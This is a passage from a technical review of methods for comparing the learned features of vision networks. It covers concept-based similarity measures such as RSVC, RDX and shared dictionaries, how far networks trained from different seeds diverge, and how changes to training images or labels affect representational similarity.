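A model can hardly use a concept that no other model shares, so RSVC estimates each concept's importance with concept integrated gradients. This method raises a patch's ten coefficients together from zero to their real values in 30 steps. At each step, it measures how steeply the model's output for the class changes with each coefficient. A concept's importance is its average slope times its coefficient. For example, if the output were 2u₁ + 0.5u₂ and a patch had the coefficients 0.3 and 0.8, the importances would be 0.6 and 0.4.

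If a concept has low similarity and high importance, one model relies on it and the other lacks it. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer, and a small vision transformer with a large one, all trained on ImageNet. Most concepts had similarities above 0.6, but each pair also had several concepts that were important for one model and that the other predicted only moderately well or poorly.

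RSVC also displays the patches for which the prediction is much too low or much too high, because a concept's top patches alone can hide what is missing. The regression minimises squared error, which prioritises accuracy on the largest coefficients and so makes misleading matches among the top patches more likely. For example, one ResNet-50 concept for the barbell class responds to hands and arms lifting a bar. Predictions from the small vision transformer were too low for patches with people and hands and too high for patches with weight plates, which suggests that the transformer has no feature for hands lifting weights.

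Kondapaneni and colleagues made these interpretations by eye. As a check, they had GPT-4o describe pairs of image collages, and its descriptions were close to their own. But the prompt asked for a difference between the collages, and GPT-4o reported a difference in meaning in all six published examples. Testing it on pairs of collages drawn from the same concept would show whether it ever reports no difference.

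### A test with a planted concept

Nobody knows in advance which concepts differ between two real networks, so Kondapaneni and colleagues introduced a known difference. They trained two ResNet-18 networks from scratch on versions of the NABirds photographs with a 20-by-20-pixel pink square pasted at random positions. In the first network's training data, the square appeared on 70% of the images of one duck species, the Common Eider, so it was a useful clue. In the second's, it appeared on half the images of every class, so it didn't help identify the species. Both networks reached about 34% accuracy.

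Every Common Eider photograph in the test images contained the pink square, but only some of the patches cut from each photograph did, so RSVC could separate the square from the bird. One of the first network's concepts consisted mainly of the square, and the second network's similarity to that concept was about 0. In the patches where the prediction was too high, the second network's activations didn't distinguish the square from ordinary background.

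A method that scored every concept low would also pass this part of the test. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore checked two of the first network's other Common Eider concepts, the bird's black and white plumage and the water behind it. The second network predicted both very well, so the low score was specific to the square.

This is good evidence that RSVC can detect a missing feature, but the case is easy. The square looks like nothing else in the photographs, and the second network's training discouraged it from representing the square. Two networks trained on the same photographs are likely to differ in subtler ways, and the test doesn't show how small a difference RSVC can detect.

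### What moves the score besides the models

Ten concepts capture some models better than others. In the last layer, the reconstruction error was 176 for the ResNet-18 and 206 for the ResNet-50, but 927 and 1,651 for the small and large vision transformers. It was 191 for the DINO model and 657 for the MAE model. These errors appear to be unscaled. If so, a model with larger activations gets a larger error for an equally good fit, and the errors can't be used to rank the models by quality of fit. Still, the comparison excludes whatever a decomposition leaves out, and Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that differences in reconstruction error may explain some of their similarity results.

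The number of concepts extracted also affects the measured similarity. Kondapaneni and colleagues tried 5, 10, 15 and 20 per class on the first 200 ImageNet classes. Extracting more concepts lowered the reconstruction error, but a disproportionate number of the added concepts were dissimilar. Perhaps the first few concepts capture large, shared patterns, and later ones fit what remains, which is more specific to one model. A stronger lasso penalty also lowers similarity, because it sets more of the weights to zero. The number of "unique" concepts in a model is therefore meaningful only relative to another comparison with the same settings.

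RSVC uses regression because best-partner matching, applied to concept coefficients instead of units, can make two models look less alike than they are. Suppose one model has a single concept for dogs' ears and snouts together, and the other has a separate concept for each. If ears and snouts vary independently and by the same amount, the combined concept has a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with each separate concept, even though both models represent both features. Regression can predict the combined concept perfectly by using the two separate concepts together.

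Kondapaneni and colleagues found that direct correlation usually gave a lower value than regression in the last layers of their four pairs of models, so they treat correlation as a noisy lower bound. They still use it to compare many layers at once because it is faster. For a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet's classes, correlation took four hours for all the layers they selected, while regression took two and a half hours for the last layer alone.

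Extracting concepts separately from each model can also miss differences between them, as Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) show with handwritten digits in *Representational Difference Explanations*. They trained a small network to recognise 3s, 5s and 8s, and compared the version after one pass through the data, which was 94% accurate, with the version after five, which was 98% accurate. NMF produced practically the same three collages for both, because the versions differed mainly in small, noisy coefficients for digits that the earlier one was unsure of, and those digits don't appear in a collage of top images.

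Their alternative, RDX, doesn't use a dictionary. It ranks the neighbours of every image in each model and looks for groups of images that are close together in one model but not in the other. For the digits, it found styles of 3, 5 and 8 that the earlier version confused. RDX also did better than NMF, SAEs and two other baselines on a test that counts how often two images from the same collage are closer in one model than in the other. But this test favours RDX, which searches for exactly such pairs. RSVC was not among the baselines. Its regression score uses every patch, so it might have detected some of what the collages missed.

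### Breaking one alignment score into concepts

In NMF, SAEs and RSVC, a concept is a direction in activation space. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2025) instead define a concept as a manifold, a region of activation space that may be curved. To find these regions, they compress the activations with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together, and then cluster them with HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points. They give each input a proximity score for each concept, which is higher the closer the input's activations are to that concept's group.

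They then compare two models with a generalised Rand index. The ordinary Rand index compares two ways of sorting the same items into groups, and it is the share of all pairs of items on which the two sortings agree, either by putting both items in one group or by separating them. The generalised version allows partial membership. If p(x) lists the proximity scores of input x in the first model and q(x) those in the second, the distance between the models is the average over all pairs of

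| ‖p(x) − p(x′)‖ − ‖q(x) − q(x′)‖ |,

and the alignment score is 1 minus this average. It is high if the inputs that one model places near the same concepts are also near shared concepts in the other.

To break the score down, Vielhaben and colleagues compute a similar distance for each pair of concepts, one from each model, using only those two concepts' proximity scores. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the best one-to-one pairing. A pair with a small distance is a shared concept, while a concept whose partner is far away belongs mostly to one model.

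In a toy example with all-or-nothing membership, two patches show tails, two show sky and two show water. The first model has a separate concept for each, while the second has one concept for tails and another for sky and water together. Of the 15 possible pairs of patches, the models disagree only on the four that combine sky with water, so the Rand index is 11/15, or 0.73. The two tail concepts separate the same pairs, so the distance between them is 0, and the disagreement comes from the sky and water concepts.

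If we match the first model's sky concept with the second model's sky-and-water concept, the two concepts disagree on eight pairs. Four of these pairs combine sky with water. The other four combine water with tails, which both models separate, but the first model uses its water concept to do so. The concept distances can therefore add up to more than the total distance. Their sum is only an upper bound, which is enough to find the concepts that two models share but not to say that one concept causes, for example, 30% of the mismatch.

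In a sanity check, the manifold definition worked better for this purpose than defining concepts as directions. Vielhaben and colleagues then applied it to four vision transformers trained with different amounts of supervision. The method depends on dense groups of points, because HDBSCAN labels scattered points as noise. A property that varies smoothly across images, such as brightness, may not form a group, although a direction can represent it easily.

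RSVC and the Rand index can also lead to different conclusions about whether a second model "has" a concept. RSVC is high if a weighted sum of the second model's units predicts the concept, even if none of that model's own ten concepts resembles it. A high Rand index requires the second model to group the inputs in a similar way.

### One dictionary for both models

No matching step is needed if both models share a dictionary from the start. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) reviews several SAEs of this kind. A crosscoder has one encoder per model. It adds the encoders' outputs together to get a shared list of coefficients, then reconstructs every model's activations from that list. A universal SAE learns to reconstruct one model's activations from another model's coefficients.

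Dhimoila and colleagues distinguish two properties that researchers have called "alignment". Translation means that passing one model's activations through the concepts reproduces the other model's activations. Concept consistency means that each concept has the same coefficient in both models for the same image. The two properties are equivalent if each dictionary reconstructs its model's activations perfectly and no two lists of coefficients produce the same activations. SAEs generally violate the second condition because they have more concepts than the activations have dimensions, although sparsity makes it rarer for two lists to produce the same activations. In practice, training for one property did not reliably produce the other. RSVC's regression is closer to a test of translation, so a high score does not guarantee that the second model has a matching concept.

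They also tested their alignment measure with human participants, who saw the images that most activate one concept and chose which of two sets of images showed its counterpart in another domain (such as a different model or type of data). The odds of a correct choice for concepts with high alignment scores were 2.75 times those for concepts from dictionaries trained without alignment, and 1.5 times those for concepts with low alignment scores from aligned dictionaries.

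A shared dictionary needs some way to represent features that only one model has. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses some concepts that are shared by all the models and others that are private to one. The shared concepts include clouds, children, distinctive textures, and layouts that span a whole image. But a shared dictionary has to be trained on all the models together, so adding a model requires more training and may change the concepts. RSVC can compare any two trained networks, and its full comparison of a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes took about 20 hours on one graphics card.

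## Do two networks that differ only in their random seed learn the same features?

Networks with different seeds agree closely in their early layers and in how they arrange whole categories of images. They agree less in deeper layers, especially on individual units and on how they arrange images within a category. The results of three early studies seemed to conflict because the studies used measures that ignore different things.

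### Three early answers

Li and colleagues compared two of their four AlexNets by matching each unit with the unit in the other network that it correlated with most strongly across ImageNet's validation images. In the first convolutional layer, these correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. The share of units with no match above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Matching units by mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relations, gave similar results, and seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

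A unit without a partner can still match a combination of several units in the other network. Li and colleagues tested this by using lasso regression to predict each unit from the other network's units. This worked in the first two layers, where a prediction needed an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They then grouped the first-layer units that predicted one another and found small shared subspaces, such as one in which four units from each network cover the same four dimensions. Within these subspaces, the networks had learned the same distinctions but divided them among their units differently, like the toy networks with rotated axes.

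The predictions were poor in the third, fourth and fifth layers. Without a penalty, the error was 0.43 to 0.48, barely below the 0.48 to 0.50 under the strongest penalty, which leaves almost no weights to predict with. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the predictions were poor because the features were unique to each network or because the fitting had gone wrong. A mild penalty lowered the error in all three layers, which suggests that the unpenalised regressions had overfitted or not finished training.

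*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) used a stricter test. Two groups of units, one from each network, match if weighted sums of the units in each group reproduce every unit in the other, with an error of at most ε times the length of that unit's activation vector. To find the largest match, the algorithm starts with all the units in both layers and repeatedly removes any unit that the other layer's remaining units can't reproduce, until every remaining unit can be reproduced. The similarity is the share of units that remain.

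Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different seeds in each of several settings, using VGG and ResNet designs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most convolutional layers had very low similarity across seeds, and in deep networks it was almost zero. Layers near the input scored higher, as did layers near the output in the more accurate networks. The researchers attribute the first to the shared images and the second to the shared labels. Even these layers contained few small groups of matching units, so their similarity did not come from single units that appeared in more than one network.

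Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks had really learned different representations or whether their measure was a bad one. The measure is strict. With ε at 0.5, a unit is kept only if the other network reproduces at least 75% of its squared activation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87. Removing one unit can also cause others to be removed. Suppose one network has a stripe unit and a wheel unit, while the other has a unit for stripes plus wheels and a unit for wheels plus fur. Stripes, wheels and fur vary independently, with equal variance and mean zero. Regression on the second network recovers two-thirds of the variance of each unit in the first, which leaves an error of 0.58 times the unit's length. This exceeds the limit of 0.5, so neither unit is kept.

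With ε at 0.6, the stripe and wheel units stay in after the first round. The wheels-plus-fur unit is removed because the first network has no information about fur, which leaves that unit with an error of 0.71. The stripe and wheel units can now be matched only to the stripes-plus-wheels unit, so their errors also rise to 0.71 and they are removed too. The final similarity is 0, even though regression had recovered most of the first network's activations.

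Kornblith and colleagues reached a more optimistic answer with CKA. Given a layer in one network, CKA could identify the corresponding layer in a network with a different seed or even a different width, while measures based on CCA failed. They also found that wider networks learn more similar representations, and that early layers need fewer units than later ones to reach their maximum similarity. But corresponding layers only have to be more similar to each other than to the other layers for CKA to match them, so they may still share only some of their features.

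All three results can hold for the same pair of networks. Suppose that in each network a layer's activations vary along 55 perpendicular directions, five with a variance of 10 and fifty with a variance of 1, and that the two networks share exactly the five large directions and have nothing in common on the fifty small ones. CKA squares the variances, so with enough images it is 500 / (500 + 50) = 0.91. Regression doesn't square them, so it recovers 50 / (50 + 50), or half, of the total variance. If every unit mixes all the directions in similar proportions, the error in predicting a unit from the other network is 0.71 times the length of its activation vector, and the similarity measure of Wang and colleagues is 0 for any ε below 0.71. Real networks that differ only in their seed also share their large principal components.

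### How far seeds diverge at each depth

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) measured the divergence layer by layer. They trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, a nine-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Only the initial weights differed, and the order of the training images was the same for every copy. The copies' accuracies ranged from 84.4% to 85.9%.

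Mehrer and colleagues compared the copies with representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each layer of a network, they computed the distance between the activations for every pair of 1,000 test images, then correlated these 499,500 distances with those from another network. They squared this correlation to get a measure they call "representational consistency" and averaged it over all 45 pairs of networks.

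Consistency was high in the first layer and fell to 44% in the last, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67. In a second design with seven layers, it fell only to 71%. In ten AlexNets trained on ImageNet, consistency was lowest in the first fully connected layer, at 62%, and rose again to 84% in the layer before the output. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, which uses such networks to model monkey visual cortex, interprets the same AlexNet results as showing consistency above 95% in the third layer. Li and colleagues had found no good match for 63% of the units in AlexNet's third layer, so networks trained from two different seeds can arrange images almost identically even though most of their units don't match.

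These percentages depend on the distance measure used. The 44% comes from correlation distance, which compares the pattern of activations and ignores their overall size. With Euclidean distance, the same layer's consistency was 74%. Mehrer and colleagues attribute part of the difference to overall activation size, which can hide differences in pattern. Consistency fell with depth under every distance measure they tried.

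They also looked at which kinds of images the networks disagreed on. Averaging the activations within each of the ten categories and comparing those averages raised the last layer's consistency from 44% to 88%. Averages over random groups of images were less consistent than the category averages, so averaging alone doesn't explain the increase. Consistency among images of the same category fell with depth about as much as overall consistency did.

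Mehrer and colleagues' explanation is that training rewards a network for separating images of cats from images of trucks but hardly constrains how it arranges the cat images relative to each other. If this is right, a concept that marks a whole category should recur more reliably across seeds than one that divides a category, such as a particular pose. They didn't extract concepts, so their data don't test this prediction.

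Dropout made networks trained from different seeds more alike. Mehrer and colleagues trained ten networks at each of nine dropout rates from 0 to 0.8. The last layer's consistency peaked at 64.7%, at a rate of 0.6. Applying dropout at test time as well, and averaging the distances over ten random samples, raised it to 67.8%, which still left about a third of the variance in distances unshared. Dropout brought each category's images closer to the category's average in the network's representation. Since these averages were already consistent across networks, the whole arrangement became more consistent. At a rate of 0.8, the averages themselves became less consistent (74%), and overall consistency declined.

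In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) extended the comparison to larger networks and several measures. They trained pairs of ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG16 and VGG19 networks from different seeds on ImageNet, and repeated the experiments on CIFAR-100. To save computation, they used only the activation at the centre of each unit's map. A randomly chosen position gave nearly the same results.

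They aligned each pair of layers in three ways: by reordering the units (the permutation score, with soft matching for layers of different sizes), by Procrustes, and by linear regression. Each score is the correlation between the two networks' activations after alignment, measured on images not used to fit the alignment.

All three scores were highest in the early layers and declined with depth. Linear scores were only slightly above Procrustes scores, so a rotation accounts for most of what any linear map can align. Training produced much of this similarity. Compared with untrained networks, the average Procrustes score was 145% higher in the first half of the layers and 494% higher in the second half. Kapoor and colleagues describe alignment in the deeper layers as still above 0.5, but this can't apply to the permutation scores, which fell well below that:

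| ImageNet network | Permutation score (lowest and highest layer) | Same score after a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.202 to 0.721 | 0.154 to 0.581 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.225 to 0.791 | 0.143 to 0.739 |
| VGG16 | 0.288 to 0.746 | 0.181 to 0.599 |
| VGG19 | 0.292 to 0.799 | 0.171 to 0.562 |

The last column applies the rotation test of Khosla and Williams to these larger networks. The permutation score fell after the rotation in nearly every layer, so the match between individual units isn't accidental. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-100, where the score of one ResNet-50 layer rose slightly.

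Kapoor and colleagues suggest ReLU is a likely reason, because reorderings of the units are the only rotations or reflections that keep every possible non-negative activation non-negative. Convolutional networks trained from different seeds therefore share some individual units, but scores in the worst layers are 0.2 to 0.3, so a label for a unit in one network will often not apply to any single unit in the other.

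The results for vision transformers were different. Kapoor and colleagues trained copies of ViT-B/16, a common base-size model, from several seeds and compared the class token at each layer. Linear and Procrustes scores were again close to each other and declined with depth. But randomly rotating the features left the permutation score about the same, so the researchers found no sign that the transformers shared individual axes.

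### When the similarity appears

Most of the alignment between seeds appeared during the first epoch, the first pass through the training images. Kapoor and colleagues computed Procrustes scores after each of the first ten epochs and found that the scores levelled off after the first, while accuracy kept rising. After one epoch, networks were already well aligned with fully trained networks from another seed. Alignment changed little in the earliest convolutional layers, because even their random filters compute nearly linear functions of the image, which are easy to align.

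In the All-CNN-C networks, consistency declined after the first epoch and leveled off after about 50 epochs. Its correlation with test accuracy during training was −0.91, so the networks became less alike as they became more accurate. This is compatible with Kapoor and colleagues' results, because they also saw slight declines in some layers.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the similarity comes more from the images, the architecture and early training dynamics than from the final solution to the task. The timing alone does not fully support this, because one epoch of ImageNet contains more than a million labelled photographs, and the labels influence every update. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure when within that epoch the alignment appears, and that their scores may miss subtle later changes that matter for the task.

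Their self-supervised experiment is better evidence that labels aren't necessary for alignment. They trained two ResNet-50 networks from different seeds with MoCo, a method that teaches a network to give matching outputs for altered copies of one image and different outputs for other images. Alignment again declined with depth, and most of it appeared in the first epoch. Rotating the axes lowered the average permutation score by about 15%. But the experiment covered only one pair of networks, and it used MoCo, so it doesn't provide a seed baseline for comparing DINO with MAE.

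### Unfamiliar images

Networks trained from different seeds differ more on images unlike the training set. Kapoor and colleagues tested the ImageNet networks on 17 altered datasets, including sketches, silhouettes, images with inverted colours or added noise, and objects with the texture of a different object. Early layers remained about as well aligned as on ordinary photographs, but later layers became less alike. In the later layers, the two networks were also less aligned on datasets where they were less accurate, and this relation grew stronger with depth.

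Jordan found a similar pattern in accuracy, which varied more between seeds on drawings than on ordinary photographs. He trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and separated real differences in accuracy from the noise of a finite test set. The estimated standard deviation between seeds was 0.034 percentage points on new images like those in ImageNet's validation set and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings.

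Jordan's study also provides indirect evidence about features. If some networks learned an important feature and others missed it, the test images that depend on it would tend to be classified correctly in the same runs. To test this, he trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs each. In one pair of test images, the first was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and the second in 60.7%. If the two were independent, both would be correct in 21.97% of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Only five pairs in the whole test set of 10,000 images deviated from independence by more than 2%.

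The seed therefore probably does not often determine whether a network learns a feature needed to classify many ordinary test images. But a network can miss a feature without making more errors if other features provide the same information. Errors were less independent on drawings. Networks that did better on ImageNet-Sketch also tended to do better on ImageNet-R, which contains many sketch-like images, although the correlation was weak (R² = 0.14).

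### Which part of the seed matters?

Earlier studies disagreed about whether the initial weights or the order of the images matters more. According to Jordan, Fort and colleagues (2019) found that the initial weights changed predictions more than the order of the images did when the learning rate was below its best value, while Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found that the order had the larger effect.

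Jordan repeated Summers and Dinneen's one-at-a-time experiment with training runs of different lengths, using 4,000 runs per condition on CIFAR-10. Varying a single source of randomness produced the full variation in accuracy only when training was long. After one epoch, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.33 percentage points when the initial weights, image order and augmentations all varied, and the variance was 25% to 40% lower when only one of them varied. After 64 epochs, the standard deviation was 0.158 points when only the initial weights varied and 0.160 when all three varied, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

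The effect of changing a single weight also depends on how long the networks train. Jordan multiplied one initial weight by 1.001 and left the rest of the run unchanged. In short training runs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of test images, compared with about 8.5% for networks with different seeds. In long runs, the two disagreement rates were almost the same. The final predictions differed more when he made the change earlier in training.

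These experiments measured predictions, and two networks with similar features can still give different answers. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that repeated ResNet runs disagree even on images that one of them classifies correctly, though less often than on misclassified ones. For features, the closest evidence is from Mehrer and colleagues, who varied only the initial weights and still saw consistency fall to 44%. They didn't vary the image order alone, so it's still unclear whether that would change the features as much.

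### Do harder tasks leave less room for differences?

In *Contravariance Theory*, Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi explain mathematically why networks trained from different seeds might converge. They formalise the contravariance principle, an earlier idea of Yamins and the philosopher Rosa Cao. According to this principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two networks that solve a hard task are more likely to be similar.

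Two networks can be weakly or strongly aligned, with both terms defined on a layer's sums before the nonlinearity. Networks A and B are weakly aligned when one linear map with an offset, T z + a, turns A's list of sums, z, into B's for every image. They are strongly aligned when each unit in A corresponds to a single unit in B, up to scale. Weak alignment in two neighbouring layers implies strong alignment in the earlier one, at least for the units that the task uses. A unit counts as used if its sum is positive for some images and negative for others, and the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight.

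The proof relies on ReLU's bend at zero. Suppose A has a stripe unit with the sum s and a wheel unit with the sum w, and B has the same axes turned by 45 degrees, so its units have sums proportional to s + w and s − w. The two networks are weakly aligned before ReLU. After ReLU, A's stripe unit outputs max(0, s), which bends where s = 0, while B's outputs bend where s = −w and s = w. No weighted sum of B's outputs can reproduce the bend at s = 0, so if A's next layer uses the stripe unit, B's next layer can't be a linear transformation of A's. For both layers to be weakly aligned, B needs a unit that bends in the same place as A's stripe unit.

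The theorem also gives a minimum for the share of matched units. If A's layer has d units, and a network of that design needs at least m used units to reach A's level of error, then at least m/d of A's units have a partner. For example, if the layer has 100 units and m is 60, at least 60% of them have a partner.

A second set of theorems assumes alignment only at the last layer. If two networks are weakly aligned there and have no redundant units, the alignment spreads backwards one layer at a time, except for a vanishingly small share of possible weight settings. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering". Real networks match only approximately at the last layer, so a further version bounds how much the mismatch can grow through earlier layers. Each layer multiplies the bound by a constant, which Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated for any real network. If every constant were 2, five layers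 would multiply the bound on the squared mismatch by 4⁵, or 1,024, which could easily make it too loose to guarantee any alignment.

The conclusion depends on the task being hard enough, on the networks being minimal, and on training not favouring the exceptional weight settings. Yamins and Nayebi leave the last two conditions to be tested. They expect the guaranteed share, m/d, to be moderate or high in real networks, and suggest measuring it by pruning units or by retraining narrower versions. If the task stays the same, adding units lowers m/d, yet Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks are more similar. The theorem sets only a minimum, so this finding is compatible with it, but it suggests that something other than minimality contributes to the similarity.

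The seed experiments fit the theory only in part. Yamins and Nayebi point to work by Thobani and colleagues (2025) on AlexNet-like networks, in which two networks trained from different seeds predict each other's activations well when these are measured before each nonlinearity, and noticeably worse when they are measured after it. They read this as a sign that the task uses the nonlinearities. But if every unit in one network were a positive multiple of a unit in the other, the match would survive ReLU. The drop therefore suggests that the units match only approximately, and the low permutation scores in deeper layers suggest the same. The timing is also hard to explain with the theory, since the theorems describe networks that have solved the task and the alignment mostly appears before that.

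Yamins and Nayebi have a good reply to the vision transformer result. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector sum called the residual stream, which includes the class token. No nonlinearity acts on the individual entries of that stream, so nothing ties a feature to a particular entry. According to their theorems, matching units should appear among the hidden units of the small fully connected networks inside each layer, and in a looser sense among the attention heads. Kapoor and colleagues compared only the class token, so their result doesn't rule this out. Repeating the rotation test on the hidden units of two vision transformers trained from different seeds would check the prediction directly.

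## How much do features change when the training images or labels change?

The difference in features between two models trained with different seeds is the baseline for judging the effect of new training data. Changing the data often changes several things at once. Dropping the waterbirds from a set of bird photographs, for example, removes images, classes and most of the watery backgrounds. Four kinds of change are worth separating: fewer images from the same source, different images of the same classes, different classes, and different labels on the same images. As measured by CKA, features change fairly little when new images of the same classes replace the old ones, while relabelling the same images can remove almost all the similarity.

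### Different images of the same classes

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, varied how many training images two networks had in common. Each training set always covered the same classes and was half the size of the original dataset. Within each class, the two sets shared a fraction α of their images, and the rest were unique to each set. At α = 0 the networks split the whole dataset between them, and at α = 1 both trained on the same half.

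They trained ResNet-18 networks on three datasets of small photographs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes with 500 training images each) and TinyImageNet (200 ImageNet classes at reduced size). For each setting they trained ten pairs of networks and computed CKA on the activations that feed the final classification layer. On CIFAR-100, the line they fitted to the scores rises from 0.45 with no shared images to 0.57 with all images shared. On TinyImageNet it rises from 0.49 to 0.61. On CIFAR-10 the scores stay at about 0.92 to 0.94.

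When two networks train on exactly the same CIFAR-100 images, the randomness of training alone lowers their CKA to 0.57. When they have no training images in common, CKA is a further 0.12 lower. On both CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, networks trained on entirely different images keep about four-fifths of the similarity found between networks trained on the same images, so the choice of images has a modest effect.

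The near-perfect CIFAR-10 scores may reflect little beyond the ten classes. Two networks have a CKA of 1 if each gives all images in a class the same feature vector and spaces the ten vectors equally far apart, regardless of which images they trained on or what they responded to in them. The training recipe used by Li, Vu and colleagues pushes networks towards this arrangement because its label smoothing of 0.1 sets the same target for every image in a class: 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the other nine.

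Kornblith and colleagues saw something close to this in CIFAR-10 networks with different seeds. In the last layer before the output, which had 64 units, the networks shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Networks can therefore score high on CIFAR-10 and still differ a lot in what they respond to within a class. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are more informative because their scores are not already near the maximum.

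Li, Vu and colleagues also computed similarity on two datasets the networks had not trained on, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), because two networks can be more similar on one dataset than on another. They report that similarity rises with the overlap in training images for nearly all the models and datasets they tried. One of the models was a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild images without labels, so the effect of shared images doesn't seem to depend on training for classification.

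This design can't show what happens when a network trains on fewer images, since every network had the same number. The paper cites earlier work in which similarity grows with the size of the dataset. A direct test would train pairs with different seeds on the same tenth of a dataset, then on the same half, then on all of it. (Experiments that stitch together networks trained on more and fewer images test whether one network can use the other's features, which is a different matter.)

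### Different classes

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, and compared them layer by layer, once on each dataset's test images. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks had similar representations in the early layers but not in the later ones. Similarity with untrained networks was much lower, so the similarity in the early layers comes from training and not just from the architecture.

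This is consistent with Olah and colleagues' finding of curve detectors in both models trained on ImageNet and models trained on Places365. But CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both contain 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs from the same larger collection, so a patch of fur or a horizon looks much the same in either. The comparison changes the classes but barely changes the kind of image, so it doesn't show that a network trained on X-rays would share those early features.

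Li, Vu and colleagues varied the overlap in classes in smaller steps. They trained each network on K classes, αK of which it shared with the other network. Similarity mostly rose with the proportion of shared classes, but on CIFAR-100 it fell. This exception is hard to explain because other things change along with the proportion of shared classes. Two networks that share half their classes also share half their images. The total number of classes the pair covers, (2 − α)K, also falls as the overlap grows. If K is 50, the pair covers 100 classes when the networks share none and 50 when they share all.

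According to the paper's abstract, overlap in images and overlap in tasks have the strongest effect when combined. This ranking is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing the overlap reduces uncertainty about the similarity score. Mutual information has no sign, so it can be as high when similarity falls steadily with overlap as when it rises. The ranking therefore shows how closely similarity tracks each kind of overlap, but readers would still need the fitted lines to see the direction and size of the change.

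### The same images with different labels

Li, Vu and colleagues built a dataset called ColorShapeDigit800K so that they could train both networks in a pair on the same images and change the task by changing only the labels. They combined an existing collection of geometric shapes with one of digits. Each image has one of 8 shapes, one of 10 digits and one of 10 colours, which makes 800 combinations.

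| Level of overlap | Label for the first network | Label for the second network | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shape | digit | 8 and 10 |
| 2A | shape and digit | shape and colour | 80 and 80 |
| 2B | shape and digit | digit and colour | 80 and 100 |
| 2C | shape and colour | digit and colour | 80 and 100 |
| 3 | shape, digit and colour | shape, digit and colour | 800 and 800 |

The fitted CKA rises from about 0.01 at the first level to about 0.65 at the third, a far larger range than the 0.12 for swapping images. The images are constant here, so the change in labels must cause the rise. The experiments with shared classes couldn't isolate the effect of the task, because any apparent effect might have come from the images that the networks shared.

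A toy example shows how two networks can have a CKA of almost zero on images they both trained on. Take four images: a circle with a 3, a circle with a 7, a square with a 3 and a square with a 7. A network that represents only the shape has the activations (1, 1, −1, −1), and one that represents only the digit has (1, −1, 1, −1). The products of matching entries add up to 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so CKA is 0. Now suppose the images also come in two colours, and each network represents two properties equally strongly, with only shape common to both. Half of each network's similarity table then matches the other's, and CKA is 0.5. If both networks represent all three properties equally strongly, CKA is 1. The real networks reach only about 0.65 when trained with identical labels, because randomness in training still makes them differ.

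The labels also become much finer across the levels, though, from 8 or 10 classes to 800. By the contravariance principle, the harder task should make networks more alike even if the overlap stayed the same. Comparing pairs of networks that both learn only the shape, with 8 classes each, would separate the two explanations. If such a pair also scored around 0.65, the number of classes would matter little.

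Li, Vu and colleagues acknowledge that results from this dataset may not be comparable with those from photographs. They chose simple shapes and digits on clean backgrounds because cluttered images would have made the features harder to control. Properties in photographs are also rarely independent. For example, a bird's species is related to its habitat, so a network trained to label bird photographs by species and one trained to label them by habitat would probably share more features than the shape and digit networks do.

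### What the labels do to individual features

The shape network could still have a feature for digits despite a CKA of 0.01. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) show why in *What shapes feature representations?*, a study of artificial images that each had one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks to classify one of these properties, then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on a layer's activations to predict each property. If the classifier succeeds, the property is decodable, meaning that the layer still contains it in an accessible form.

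In the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, the linear classifier could identify colour perfectly, shape less well and texture least well. Training on labels for one property made that property easier to decode, unless the classifier already identified it perfectly. The other properties became harder to decode than in the untrained network, but accuracy stayed above the chance level of 14.3%. CKA gives little weight to weakly represented features, so it would miss most of what remains of these properties.

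Hermann and Lampinen also measured similarity between networks, by correlating their tables of distances between images. Networks trained on the same task were much more alike than networks trained on different tasks. Every task had seven classes, so the number of classes can't explain this difference. A network trained on one property was even more similar to an untrained network than to a network trained on another property. This is compatible with the CIFAR result, in which trained networks resembled each other more than untrained ones, because the CIFAR networks agreed only in their early layers and Hermann and Lampinen compared upper layers.

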